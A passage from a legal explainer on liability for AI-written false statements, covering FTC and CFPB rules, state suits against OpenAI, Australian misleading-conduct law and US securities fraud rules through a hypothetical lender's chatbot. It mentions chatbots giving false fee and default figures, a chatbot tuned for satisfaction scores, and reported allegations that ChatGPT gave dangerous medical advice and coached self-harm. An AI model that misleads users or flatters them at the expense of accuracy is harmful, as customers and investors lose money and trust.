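The law the CFPB enforces comes closest to matching the penalty to the level of fault while letting customers recover their losses in every case. Its effect depends largely on whether the Bureau brings cases, and since 2025 the Trump administration has tried to cut most of the Bureau's staff.

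### When does a disclaimer help?

The lender might have put a line under the chat window saying "AI can make mistakes. Please check important information." The FTC would ask whether customers still formed a false belief after seeing everything the lender showed them.

Small print can be enough to disclose a minor detail. In a case against the oven maker Litton, the FTC accepted a fine-print note that a survey covered the technicians of "Litton and one other brand". It rejected another note in the same advertising, saying that the survey included only agencies authorized by Litton, because that fact undermined the headline. In the Listerine case, the makers conceded that the mouthwash did not absolutely prevent colds but then promised fewer of them. The FTC held that this routine concession did not correct the false message.

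The line under the chat window resembles the Listerine concession. It is the same whether the chatbot's answer is right or wrong, and the next thing the customer reads is a confident statement that repayment is free. The FTC's recent work on AI relies on a figure that, more than 90% of the time, consumers accept AI answers without checking them. If the lender's borrowers behaved like that, at least 1,800 of the 2,000 would still have believed the false answer.

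The loan contract would not cure the deception either. At the car dealer Peacock Buick, customers signed contracts showing that credit life insurance was optional, but the FTC found that salespeople had sometimes led them to ignore that part. A chatbot that answers a question about the contract can also lead a customer to ignore what it says, because the customer asked the question in order to avoid reading the contract.

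A correction works better when customers cannot miss it. In a case against the contest promoter D.L. Blair, the FTC decided that the text of an advertisement had corrected a possibly misleading headline, since nobody could enter the contest without reading the text. The lender could show "Early repayment fee: $300" on the last screen before payment and make the borrower confirm it. Few people would then lose money to the chatbot's false answer. The FTC could still object to that answer, because a later correction does not always cure a deception. Better still, the lender could program the chatbot to answer fee questions by displaying the figure from the borrower's contract.

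Refunding the fees afterwards would not cancel the violation either. In a case against Sears, the FTC held that a money-back guarantee is no defense to a charge of deceptive advertising, though an honored guarantee may affect whether the agency brings a case.

### Has the FTC acted on false chatbot answers?

As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have brought a case over a chatbot's false answer to a customer. Its AI cases have mostly concerned people's claims about AI products. Workado, for example, advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to Law360's *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims*, the tool was 53% accurate on general-purpose text in independent testing.

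The FTC's case against Rytr came closer to AI-generated falsehoods. Rytr sold a writing service that could produce unlimited consumer reviews, and the FTC alleged that the company gave users the means to deceive people. Rytr settled in December 2024 and accepted an order banning it from offering the service. Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* reports that the FTC set the order aside a year later. Even in that case, the users who posted the reviews would have been the deceivers.

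The FTC's most direct position on false answers is in a proposed policy statement. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to explain when its deception rule overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models". The deadline was March 11, 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*. The FTC voted 2–0 to publish the proposal, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and released it on July 7. It took comments until July 31 and does not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

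The FTC (2026) is mainly concerned with companies that distort their systems' answers for undisclosed ideological reasons. It proposes to treat undisclosed "steering" away from what users want as deceptive, and repeats that a company's motives are irrelevant. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026), however, the agency does not think hallucinations raise a section 5 problem "in and of themselves", though a company may deceive people by misrepresenting how likely they are. The article contrasts this with 2023 guidance on chatbots in which the CFPB warned financial companies that a wrong answer may be illegal where the law requires accurate information.

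The FTC's distinction seems odd given its own test, because a borrower loses $300 whether the lender steered the chatbot towards the false answer or the chatbot made a mistake. The distinction makes more sense for a developer's advertising. If a developer claims that its system tries to give the best answer it can, a hidden objective contradicts that claim, but a mistake does not. The lender's problem is that the answer is false, however the chatbot came to write it. Since the FTC addresses the proposal to companies that market AI systems, the lender should not be able to use it as a general excuse for wrong answers about its own fees.

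If the proposal did apply to the lender, a test that ignores intent would depend on why the chatbot gave the false answer. The lender tuned its chatbot for satisfaction scores and presumably did not tell borrowers. If that tuning caused the false answer, the FTC could call it undisclosed steering. Otherwise, the lender could call it a hallucination.

Sayyed supports the exception for hallucinations but criticizes much of the rest. He thinks the FTC inferred a promise of undistorted answers from slogans that few people take literally. The fact that consumers accept answers unchecked proves that they rely on AI systems, but not what they believe about how companies train them. They may well expect a system to balance accuracy against safety, tone and legality. He would limit the policy to things people can verify, such as whether a system consulted the sources it named, and that limit would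 still leave a loan fee covered.

He also rejects the argument that the FTC Act overrides state laws on AI outputs, because a company could comply with both by obeying the state law and telling customers that it had adjusted its system.

### State consumer statutes

Every US state has its own consumer protection statute, and most let customers sue. Many of these statutes resemble section 5, but they vary in how much fault they require and when.

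| State | What the claimant must show about the seller's state of mind |
|---|---|
| Iowa | Nothing, if the attorney general seeks an injunction or refunds over a false statement |
| Florida | Nothing for the violation itself, but a civil penalty requires that the seller knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive |
| Idaho | The seller knew, or with due care should have known, what it was doing |
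| Kansas | For many listed misrepresentations, the seller knew or had reason to know that they were false |
| Massachusetts | Nothing for ordinary damages, but a knowing or willful violation at least doubles and at most triples them |

"Willful" has confusingly different legal meanings. In the criminal case against the Bank of New England, it meant disregarding a known duty, but under Florida's and Arizona's consumer statutes, a violation is willful if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive. Florida's penalty of up to $10,000 per violation therefore requires little more than negligence. For 2,000 false answers, the maximum would be $20 million.

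A "should have known" standard also avoids most disputes over whose knowledge counts as the company's. The court can ask what a reasonable lender would have found out instead of combining what the engineer and the contracts officer knew. A reasonable lender would have run the audit. The lender here would probably lose under all five statutes, but it could resist a claim for doubled damages in Massachusetts by arguing that it did not knowingly violate the statute.

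Not every borrower would benefit. Some states exempt banks or other regulated lenders from their consumer statutes. Utah requires knowledge or intent for many deceptive acts, which could defeat other claims even though the state bars defendants from blaming AI.

### The state suits against OpenAI

Nine states are testing statutes of this kind in lawsuits against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Florida sued on June 1, 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts on October 14. The allegations cover both how OpenAI described ChatGPT and what ChatGPT told people.

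The first group is much closer to an ordinary advertising case. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) describes advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm and social media posts that present it as useful for managing users' healthcare. Florida alleges that these advertisements do not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong or make things up. It also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whom it is suing personally, as promoting a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket".

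OpenAI could call that last phrase *puffery*, meaning exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. Sayyed puts a similar slogan, "Like an expert in your pocket", in that category. But context can turn puffery into a factual claim. The FTC once refused to excuse an ad that called a television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the ad's other exaggerated claims made the phrase more believable. Florida would have a stronger case against ads that show ChatGPT doing specific jobs.

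Florida alleges that ChatGPT's answers are often false. It cites an international study in which roughly 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news had problems, and conversations in which ChatGPT made wild claims about school shootings and the Holocaust. But in that part of the complaint, Florida uses the answers mainly as evidence that OpenAI's advertising was misleading.

Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI also includes claims that require different levels of fault. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the ten counts include strict liability, negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and violations of the consumer statute. In its announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the state accuses OpenAI of acting knowingly and suppressing internal safety warnings. The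 state may need to prove this for the fraud count, but for an order under the consumer statute it needs to show only that consumers were likely to be misled.

The October suits also combine the two kinds of allegation. *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. That claim is about the company's own statements, and Arizona put it in the title of its release, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans* about ChatGPT's safety. Iowa's Attorney General, Brenna Bird, made both kinds of claim in one sentence, quoted in *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (Carolino, 2026). She accused OpenAI of calling ChatGPT safe while the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice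 and coaches people to kill themselves, "all while pretending to be their fake friend".

The allegations about ChatGPT's own words are harder to fit into a law on deception. Wrong medical advice is plainly a misleading output. A chatbot that encourages someone to hurt themselves may do far more damage without stating anything false, so the ban on *unfair* practices suits that conduct better. A chatbot that poses as a compassionate friend falls between these cases. It may give a lonely teenager a false belief about what they are talking to, but a judge would have to decide what a reasonable teenager believes about a chatbot and whether that belief affects how they use it.

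OpenAI replies that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will continue to improve them. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports the company's position that ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, users under 18 need a parent's permission, and the version for teenagers has safeguards against content about self-harm, violence and eating disorders. The company also wants rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". Fortune notes that all the incidents in the October suits may predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced the version for teenagers. OpenAI's reply addresses the danger to children more directly than the charge that it overstated ChatGPT's reliability.

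Even if the states won completely on the advertising claims, the lender's borrowers would gain little. People at OpenAI wrote or approved the advertisements, so no court has to decide whether a machine's sentence counts as the company's. The lender also never boasted about its chatbot. A ruling that ChatGPT's medical answers were themselves deceptive statements by OpenAI would help the borrowers more.

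### Australia's rule on misleading conduct

Australian law is simpler and more favourable to customers. Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law prohibits businesses from engaging in conduct that is misleading or deceptive, or likely to mislead or deceive. A business can breach it without intending to mislead anyone or even being careless. Section 12DA of the Australian Securities and Investments Commission Act sets a nearly identical rule for financial services, so it would apply to the lender.

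Anyone who loses money because of the conduct can claim damages, again without proving fault. An Australian court could therefore award the borrowers their $600,000 on the same facts that defeat an FTC claim for refunds. The business's state of mind still affects some remedies. A court can reduce the damages if the borrowers were careless, unless the business intended to cause the loss or caused it by fraud.

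Knowledge also matters when deciding whether individuals are liable. In *Yorke v Lucas* (1985), an agency helping to sell a business passed on false turnover figures. The agency was liable even though it did not know the figures were false. Its managing director was not personally liable, because a person is liable for involvement in someone else's contravention only if they know the essential facts. The lender's product manager would likewise not be personally liable if she did not know what the chatbot was saying.

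Australian courts are skeptical of small print too. The internet provider TPG advertised unlimited broadband for A$29.99 a month in large type and disclosed less prominently that customers also had to rent a phone line for A$30. In 2013 the High Court of Australia agreed with the trial judge that the main message was misleading and restored a penalty of A$2 million.

The best argument for a company whose computer writes something false comes from *Google Inc v ACCC*, which the High Court also decided in 2013. The ACCC is Australia's consumer regulator. People who searched Google for the travel agency Harvey World Travel saw an advertisement with that name as its headline, but it linked to a competitor, STA Travel. The advertisement was misleading, and the court had to decide whether Google, as well as the advertiser, had engaged in misleading conduct.

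A lower appeals court thought Google had itself misled users, because its system had produced the advertisement in response to the user's search. The High Court unanimously disagreed. The advertiser had chosen the words, the link and the search terms that would trigger the advertisement, and Google's program had carried out those choices. Ordinary users would have understood that the message came from the advertiser and that Google was not endorsing it. The judges relied on the point in *Yorke v Lucas* that a business does not itself mislead anyone when it is obviously just passing on someone else's information without endorsing it.

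The lender can't use this argument. No advertiser or other outsider wrote "early repayment is free", and a borrower who reads it in the lender's own chat window will take it as the lender's answer. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar view in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The developer of the lender's model has a better defense, since most borrowers would not know the developer was involved.

A general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT is a harder case. Its developer could argue that the answer derives from other people's writing and was prompted by the user's question. But a question only sets the topic, whereas Google's advertisers chose the words. Millions of people wrote the training text, and the user usually cannot tell whether any of them wrote anything like the answer. When an answer contains a made-up claim, there may be no earlier speaker.

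The *Google* reasoning fits better when a chatbot accurately quotes a named source. If the chatbot says a shop's website lists a price of A$50, and the website does, the developer can say that it passed on the shop's statement. If the website lists A$80, the shop never made that statement, and the reader has no reason to suspect that the chatbot changed the price.

Australian judges have held a company responsible for misleading results from its own algorithm. The hotel comparison site Trivago told users it would help them find the cheapest rates, but its ranking system gave great weight to how much booking sites paid it per click. In about two-thirds of listings, the most prominent offer was not the cheapest. The Federal Court found this misleading in 2020 and later imposed a penalty of A$44.7 million. The booking sites supplied the prices, just as the advertisers had supplied the words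 to Google, but Trivago chose which price to recommend.

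## How does securities law grade false statements, and how does it compare with consumer law?

If the lender's shares trade on a stock exchange, its software can mislead investors as well as borrowers. Suppose it runs a second chatbot on its investor-relations page. In the latest quarter, the proportion of its loans in default rose from 4% to 5%, but the lender has not announced this yet. The chatbot tells 300 investors that defaults have fallen. Each of them buys 100 shares at $20, and the price drops to $18 when the lender publishes the true figure. Together they lose $60,000.

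In another version of the example, an AI system drafts the lender's quarterly report and makes the same mistake. The chief financial officer signs the report without noticing it.

Some US securities rules on false statements require proof of something close to fraud, others require only carelessness, and one makes a company pay for an innocent mistake.

### Fraud under Rule 10b-5

Most investors who sue over a false statement rely on Rule 10b-5, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The rule prohibits false statements of material fact, and omissions that make a statement misleading, in connection with buying or selling a security. The Sixth Circuit's *Ansfield et al. v. Omnicare et al* (2014) lists much the same elements as ordinary fraud, including scienter and reliance, but also requires a connection with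 a purchase or sale and *loss causation*, meaning the falsehood caused the loss.

The rule's ban on false statements does not mention intent. The scienter requirement comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976). The president of a small Chicago brokerage had persuaded customers to put money into high-interest "escrow" accounts that did not exist, and kept the money. After he killed himself in 1968, leaving a note that revealed the fraud, the customers sued the brokerage's auditors for failing to notice that he let nobody else open his mail. They accused the auditors of "inexcusable negligence" but expressly not of fraud.

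The Court rejected the claim. Section 10(b) lets the SEC ban any "manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance", and the Court thought those words described knowing or intentional misconduct. The SEC's Rule 10b-5 could not go further than the statute. The Court also noted that wherever Congress had expressly given investors a right to sue, it had specified whether they had to prove knowledge, negligence or neither. Congress had put procedural limits on the negligence claims, and investors could have avoided those limits if Rule 10b-5 had let them sue for negligence.

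The Supreme Court left open, in a footnote, whether recklessness is enough for securities fraud. The appeals courts that have since considered the question have accepted it, and they often define recklessness as an extreme departure from ordinary care that creates an obvious danger of misleading investors. In *Makor Issues & Right v. Tellabs Incorporated*, Judge Richard Posner (2008) explained that the size of a risk is evidence that the defendant knew about it. An executive who had read several transcripts in which the investor chatbot got figures wrong could hardly claim not to know of the risk.

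### Carelessness under section 17(a)

The SEC has an easier option when a company is selling securities. In the Supreme Court case *Aaron v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1980), two salesmen at a New York brokerage had promoted shares in Lawn-A-Mat, a lawn-care company. They told investors that the company would start selling a new small car within six weeks, but it had no such plans and was losing money. Lawn-A-Mat's lawyer called the salesmen's supervisor twice to complain. The supervisor promised that the false statements would stop and told one of the salesmen to call the lawyer, but did nothing else.

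The SEC sued him under Rule 10b-5 and section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933. The Court held that even the SEC must prove scienter under Rule 10b-5. It read the three clauses of section 17(a) separately:

- clause 1 bans any "device, scheme, or artifice to defraud", and requires scienter;
- clause 2 bans obtaining money or property by means of a false statement of material fact, and does not;
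- clause 3 bans any practice that "operates or would operate as a fraud or deceit upon the purchaser", and does not.

The Court reasoned that clause 3 concerns the effect on investors rather than the seller's culpability. This makes it similar to the FTC's deception test, although lower courts generally require the SEC to prove negligence.

The lender was probably negligent if it let a chatbot answer questions about its finances without checking the answers. But section 17(a) applies only to the offer or sale of securities. If the 300 investors bought existing shares from other shareholders, the lender sold nothing and received none of their money. If it was issuing new shares that week, clause 2 would fit well.

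The investors could not bring this claim themselves, because most courts have refused to let private claimants sue under section 17(a). The SEC can ask for a penalty and pass the money on to the investors. Before adjustment for inflation, the highest ordinary penalty for a company is $50,000 per violation, rising to $250,000 if the violation involved fraud or reckless disregard of a regulatory requirement.

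### Innocent mistakes under section 11

A company that sells shares to the public normally has to file a *registration statement* describing its business and finances. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the document contained a material falsehood. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog reports a ruling that section 11 imposes strict liability, so investors do not have to allege that anyone knew of the falsehood.

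The company cannot defend itself by proving that it took care, but its directors, the officers who signed and the banks that underwrote the sale can. They must show that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement was true. They can mostly rely on an expert, such as an auditor, for the parts that the expert has certified. An AI system cannot count as an expert, because section 11 requires a person whose profession lends authority to the statement and who has consented in writing. A director who trusted an AI system's summary of the loan book would still have to show a reasonable investigation.

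Section 11 does not cover the investor chatbot's answers, because they are not in a registration statement. It could cover the AI-drafted report, because companies that regularly sell shares often incorporate their periodic reports into the registration statement by reference. If the lender then sold 5 million new shares at $20 and the price fell to $18 because of the error, it could owe $10 million even if everyone there had been careful.

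Investors who also accuse the company of fraud can lose part of this advantage. In *Hunter v. Elanco Animal Health* (August 2026), investors based fraud claims and Securities Act claims on the same conduct, according to A&O Shearman's *Seventh Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Putative Class Action* (2026). The court held that both had to meet the stricter pleading standard for fraud, even though the complaint said the Securities Act claims were not about fraud. Investors misled by an AI drafting error would do better to describe it as a mistake from the start.

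### Predictions and opinions

"Defaults have fallen" is a statement about the past. If the chatbot had written that defaults *will* fall, private investors would have a much harder case. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a safe harbor for forward-looking statements, which requires investors to prove actual knowledge, not just recklessness. If the defendant is a company, they must prove that an executive officer made or approved the prediction knowing it was false. A company can also protect itself by labeling a statement as a prediction and adding meaningful warnings.

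Under this rule, the lender is safest from private suits when its executives supervise the chatbot least, because an executive officer who never sees the chatbot's predictions cannot have approved one knowing it was false. The safe harbor does not stop the SEC from suing, and it does not cover a company's first sale of shares to the public. It also does not protect the factual part of a mixed statement. Tellabs, a maker of telecommunications equipment, told investors that its main product was "still going strong". Posner treated this as partly a prediction and partly a claim about current sales, and only the prediction was eligible for protection.

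The Supreme Court set a separate rule for opinions in its 2015 decision about Omnicare, a pharmacy company that had told investors it believed its contracts were lawful. A sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. A company can be liable if it did not hold the opinion or if the opinion included a false fact. It can also be liable for omitting facts about the basis for the opinion if the omission would mislead a reasonable investor.

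Lawyers advise companies to use phrases such as "we believe" for this reason. In August 2025, a federal court in California dismissed investors' claims about the AI features of GitLab, a software company. *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (Pao, Waxman and Piroli, 2026) attributes the result partly to GitLab's regular use of "we believe", "we think" and "we feel".

The phrase "we believe" may protect a company less when a machine writes it. Suppose the AI-drafted report contains the sentence "we believe defaults have peaked", and nobody at the lender has considered whether they have. Investors could argue that the lender did not hold the belief, or that readers would expect some human analysis behind it. The lender's best answer would be that the chief financial officer read the sentence and agreed with it. That answer would not work for the chatbot's opinions, because nobody at the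 lender reads them before they reach investors.

### Whose state of mind makes the company liable?

In a Rule 10b-5 case, the investors' complaint must set out facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter. The Supreme Court explained that phrase in 2007, at an earlier stage of the *Tellabs* litigation. *The Supreme Court Rejects the Seventh Circuit's Lenient Standard* reports an 8–1 vote. A court considers all the alleged facts together and compares the guilty explanation with the innocent ones. The case continues only if the guilty explanation is cogent and at least as compelling as any innocent one.

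This comparison is difficult for a plaintiff to win against a chatbot's owner, because it is always plausible that the chatbot simply made a mistake. In *Elanco*, the court thought it plausible that executives had meant to deceive investors about demand for the company's animal-health products, but it dismissed the claim because it was more plausible that they believed in their sales program.

Investors must also meet the standard before they can demand the company's documents, so they depend on insiders. The *Tellabs* complaint used 26 confidential sources. According to A&O Shearman, the *Elanco* court steeply discounted four of the five former employees quoted because they had no direct access to information about the executives' thinking. Guessing is also risky. In May 2026, a court ordered a law firm to pay about $287,000 after it filed a complaint against an airline company with only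 bare assertions of scienter.

Appeals courts disagree about whose scienter counts as the company's. In *Southland* (2004), the Fifth Circuit looked at the state of mind of the officials who make, issue, order or approve a statement, or who supply information or wording for it. It refused to rely on the collective knowledge of all the company's staff, because an old rule about fraud requires the guilty state of mind to exist in a person who makes the false statement or causes it to be made.

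Posner, writing for the Seventh Circuit, agreed that combining what different employees innocently know does not establish fraud. In his example, a company has no scienter if a clerk accidentally overstates its earnings and senior managers carelessly repeat the figure. But he thought investors could sometimes prove a company's scienter without naming the guilty person. If General Motors announced that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none, somebody senior must have approved such a dramatic announcement and would have known it was false. The Second and Ninth Circuits have left room for similar inferences.

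The Sixth Circuit chose a middle course in its own *Omnicare* decision, separate from the Supreme Court's. It worried that under the *Southland* rule, a company could protect itself by keeping bad news from the people who write its statements. But one of its earlier opinions, read broadly, could have made a company liable because a junior employee in another country knew the truth. The court settled on three groups of people: those who issue the statement, those who help prepare or approve it, and senior managers or directors who ratify, recklessly disregard or tolerate the falsehood afterwards. The scholars who had proposed this list also included the corporation itself, but the court left that out as "highly theoretical".

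| Court | Whose scienter counts | The chatbot's answer | The AI-drafted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit | Officials who make, order or approve the statement, or contribute to it | Probably nobody, unless an official ran the chatbot recklessly | The officer who signed, or whoever supplied the figure |
| Sixth Circuit | Those people, plus senior managers and directors who tolerate the falsehood later | A senior manager who saw the answer and left it uncorrected | The same people as in the Fifth Circuit, plus such a manager |
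| Seventh Circuit | Individuals, but investors need not name them if someone senior must have known | Nobody, unless someone senior reviewed the answers | Senior officers, if they could not have missed the error |

The most prominent recent test of the Fifth Circuit's rule was a trial in Texas. Investors accused Exxon Mobil of misstating the condition of its Canadian oil sands and Rocky Mountain gas operations in its 2015 annual report. Exxon's lawyers at King & Spalding put the alleged damages at about $3 billion. According to Goodwin's *Securities Snapshot* (2026), the judge told jurors that a company has the required state of mind only when "a single corporate official" has it. The jury found for Exxon in May 2026, and the judge later refused a new trial.

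Goodwin presents the instruction as an important protection for companies. But Bloomberg Law's *ExxonMobil Wins at Securities Trial Over Downturn Accounting* (2026) reports that the jurors found the investors had not proved any misrepresentation. If so, the question of whose knowledge counted may not have affected the verdict. The Supreme Court does not appear to have resolved the split as of early December 2026.

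### Who makes a chatbot's statement?

A private claimant under the false-statement clause of Rule 10b-5 must sue the person or company that *made* the statement. The Supreme Court defined "made" narrowly in *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), where an investment adviser had helped prepare misleading prospectuses for mutual funds. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the maker of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over it, including its content and whether to publish it. It compared the adviser to a speechwriter and concluded that only the funds had made the statements.

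The developer of the investor chatbot's model has even less control than a speechwriter over what reaches investors, so it almost certainly did not make the statement about defaults. The chatbot cannot be the maker either, because it isn't a legal person. The lender should count as the maker, even if it argues that nobody made the statement because nobody there chose the words. Authority over a statement means the power to control it, and the lender decided which questions its chatbot could answer and published the answers under its own name.

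*Janus* left a gap for people who knowingly pass on someone else's lie, and *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019) partly closed it. Francis Lorenzo, an investment banker, emailed investors that a client had $10 million in assets, although he knew the company had written off almost all of them. His boss had supplied the content, so Lorenzo was not its maker under *Janus*. The Court held him liable anyway, because someone who spreads a false statement with intent to defraud can violate the parts of Rule 10b-5 that ban fraudulent schemes and practices.

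If an investor-relations manager at the lender forwards the chatbot's answer to a stock analyst, *Lorenzo* covers her only if she knows the answer is false and means to deceive. An investor could argue that *Lorenzo* also covers a manager who learns of the error and leaves the chatbot running because the share price is rising. That would be a good argument, since each new conversation spreads the falsehood again.

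The Washington Legal Foundation (2014), which generally favors limits on corporate liability, argued that the Sixth Circuit's rule on corporate scienter conflicts with *Janus*. The conflict is not obvious, because *Janus* determines which defendant made a statement, while the Sixth Circuit was deciding whose knowledge to attribute to a company that had already made one.

### The investor chatbot

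The lender therefore made a false statement about a fact that matters to investors. "Defaults have fallen" is also specific enough to be actionable. In *Newtyn Partners v. Alliance Data*, described in A&O Shearman's *Sixth Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Securities Class Action* (2026), a company praised the "stable client base" of its loyalty program while some clients were thinking of leaving. The court found the phrase too general to mislead anyone about particular contracts. A lender whose chatbot told investors only that "our borrowers remain strong" might avoid liability for the same reason.

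Scienter is the main obstacle. An analyst in the finance department knows that defaults rose but has nothing to do with the chatbot, while an engineer has seen the answer but not the figures. None of the three courts would combine the two employees' knowledge. The General Motors inference doesn't help either, however absurd the error. Even if the chatbot had written that the lender had no defaults at all, this would not suggest a senior official knew the statement was false, because no official had to approve the answer before it reached an investor.

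The investors' best argument is that a particular executive was reckless in launching the chatbot. A footnote in *Southland* cites, for comparison, an earlier case in which a trial court thought a company might be liable if its managers "had recklessly failed to set up a procedure" for giving the market correct information. This is thin authority, but under that approach investors would not have to show that anyone knew about the particular false answer. A court could find the danger obvious if the executive let an untested chatbot discuss unpublished financial results. But if the lender had tested it on hundreds of such questions and found no errors, the launch was at most careless.

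Investors would also have difficulty proving reliance. In most class actions, they don't have to show that each of them read the false statement. Under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a court can presume that the price of a widely traded share reflects public information, so anyone who bought at that price relied on that information indirectly. The chatbot gave its answers in private conversations, so each of the 300 investors would probably have to prove that they read the answer, which the lender's logs could show, and that they bought because of it.

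Investors would also have to prove that the falsehood caused them a loss. If the lender had already published the 5% figure, the share price would have reflected it. An investor who believed the chatbot would then have paid a fair price for the shares, even though its answer was just as false.

### The AI-drafted report

The quarterly report is a simpler case in some ways because a human maker signed it. The chief executive and chief financial officer must certify such reports, so investors know whose state of mind to examine. Investors can also use the *Basic* presumption because the report is public. If the false figure kept the share price $2 too high while investors bought 10 million shares, the lender could owe them $20 million.

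But if the finance chief was merely careless, Posner's example of the clerk applies almost exactly. It makes little difference whether a clerk or a program misread the figures, since neither meant to deceive. *Can AI Act With Scienter?*, a short commentary on AI-drafted disclosures, suggests that the real issue may be whether using AI for such disclosures is itself reckless. That seems too broad. Using AI to produce a draft that accountants check against the books is not an extreme departure from ordinary care, though publishing its figures unchecked after it has made similar mistakes in earlier drafts might be.

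The size of the error matters more here than with the chatbot. If the report claimed that the lender had no defaults, a court could reasonably doubt that its finance chief signed it in good faith. A misstatement of one or two percentage points is easier to explain as a mistake.

Even a clear falsehood does not help investors under Rule 10b-5 if it had no effect on the share price. In April 2026, a federal court refused to let investors in the battery company Enovix sue as a class. They alleged that a letter to shareholders had concealed failed tests of factory equipment, but the share price had risen when Enovix revealed that it had waived the testing requirement.

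### Exaggerated claims about AI

Investors have brought many cases about AI, mostly over statements made by people. In March 2024, the SEC charged two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, with *AI washing*, which means exaggerating a company's AI abilities. *Inflated AI claims are under fire* (Weiner, 2026) reports that one had called itself "the first regulated AI financial advisor".

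The consulting firm CRA's *AI-related securities litigation* (2026) counts 87 class actions over AI-related statements between 2021 and March 2026. Investors filed 9 in 2023, 23 in 2024, 21 in 2025 and 7 in the first quarter of 2026. Thirty-seven of the 87 allege AI washing, while 67 concern demand for AI products or the company's ability to make money from them. Other counts are lower because they use different definitions. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) cites Cornerstone Research's figure of 16 filings in 2025.

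None of the eight categories in the CRA study covers false statements written by an AI system. The case closest to the lender's business concerns Upstart, whose software assesses loan applications. Investors allege that the company exaggerated how far AI had automated its lending and that staff often had to step in. Whether or not the allegations are true, people at Upstart chose the words, so a court can examine what they knew in the usual way.

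Securities cases still offer some guidance on wording. Investors sued General Motors and its self-driving unit, Cruise, over statements that Cruise's cars were "fully driverless" and had "Level 4 autonomy". The court dismissed the claims about "fully driverless" because the phrase only meant that no safety driver sat in the car. It let the claims about "Level 4" continue because that term has a technical definition that the cars might not have met. The lender could face the same problem if its chatbot reports a fall in "non-performing loans" without applying the accounting definition of that term.

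The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of claims that Tesla had misled investors about its self-driving technology. Pao and colleagues explain that missed deadlines were weaker evidence of fraud because Tesla had warned that the technology was complex. A warning that the lender's chatbot makes mistakes would help the lender less, because it would also show that the lender knew of the risk.

### Consumer and securities law compared

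| | Consumer law | Securities law |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | None for an FTC order or CFPB refunds; some penalties and state claims require carelessness or knowledge | Scienter under Rule 10b-5; negligence under two clauses of section 17(a); none for the company under section 11 |
| Reliance | The FTC needs only a likelihood that consumers would be misled; state rules for private claims vary | Investors must prove it under Rule 10b-5, but can often presume it from the market price; usually unnecessary under section 11 and in SEC cases |
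| Who may sue | The FTC, the CFPB and state attorneys general; customers under most state statutes | The SEC under Rule 10b-5 and section 17(a); investors under Rule 10b-5 and section 11 |
| Remedies | Orders to stop, refunds and penalties; multiplied damages in some states | Damages for investors' losses; SEC injunctions, penalties and recovery of profits |
| Defenses | A correction that customers cannot miss; good faith can reduce some penalties | Due diligence for individuals under section 11; the safe harbor for predictions; proof that something else caused the loss |

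One reason for the difference is who gains from the false statement. The lender collected $600,000 in fees from borrowers after its first chatbot told them repayment was free, so a refund only returns what the lender gained. When the AI-drafted report misstates defaults, investors who overpay for shares lose $20 million to the shareholders who sold to them. The lender gains little or nothing, and its current shareholders, who may include some of the victims, pay the damages, so it makes sense to require more fault before imposing them.

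The same reasoning explains much of the variation within securities law. Section 11 imposes strict liability on a company that sold the shares and received the money. Section 17(a)(2) does not require scienter, but the defendant must have obtained money or property. Rule 10b-5 applies even to a company that sold nothing, but the scienter requirement limits how often such a company has to pay.

Congress also worried about weak lawsuits that companies settle just to avoid legal costs, and about companies that might stop making predictions for fear of being sued. It responded with the strict pleading standard and the safe harbor. The FTC instead filters out weak cases by choosing which ones to bring.

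The distinction between returning a gain and paying for someone else's loss carries over well to AI outputs, because a court can apply it without determining what anyone knew. Section 11's distinction between the company and its individual officers also carries over well. The company cannot escape liability by blaming its software, but officers can escape it by showing that they checked the software's output.

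Rules that depend on human approval work poorly for chatbots. The General Motors inference and the safe harbor's executive-officer requirement both rely on someone senior reading important statements before the company makes them. Someone senior still reads a quarterly report, even if AI drafted it, but no one reviews a chatbot's answers before investors see them. The lack of review may help the lender under Rule 10b-5, but it doesn't help investors who read a false answer.

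## What have courts decided about false statements written by AI?

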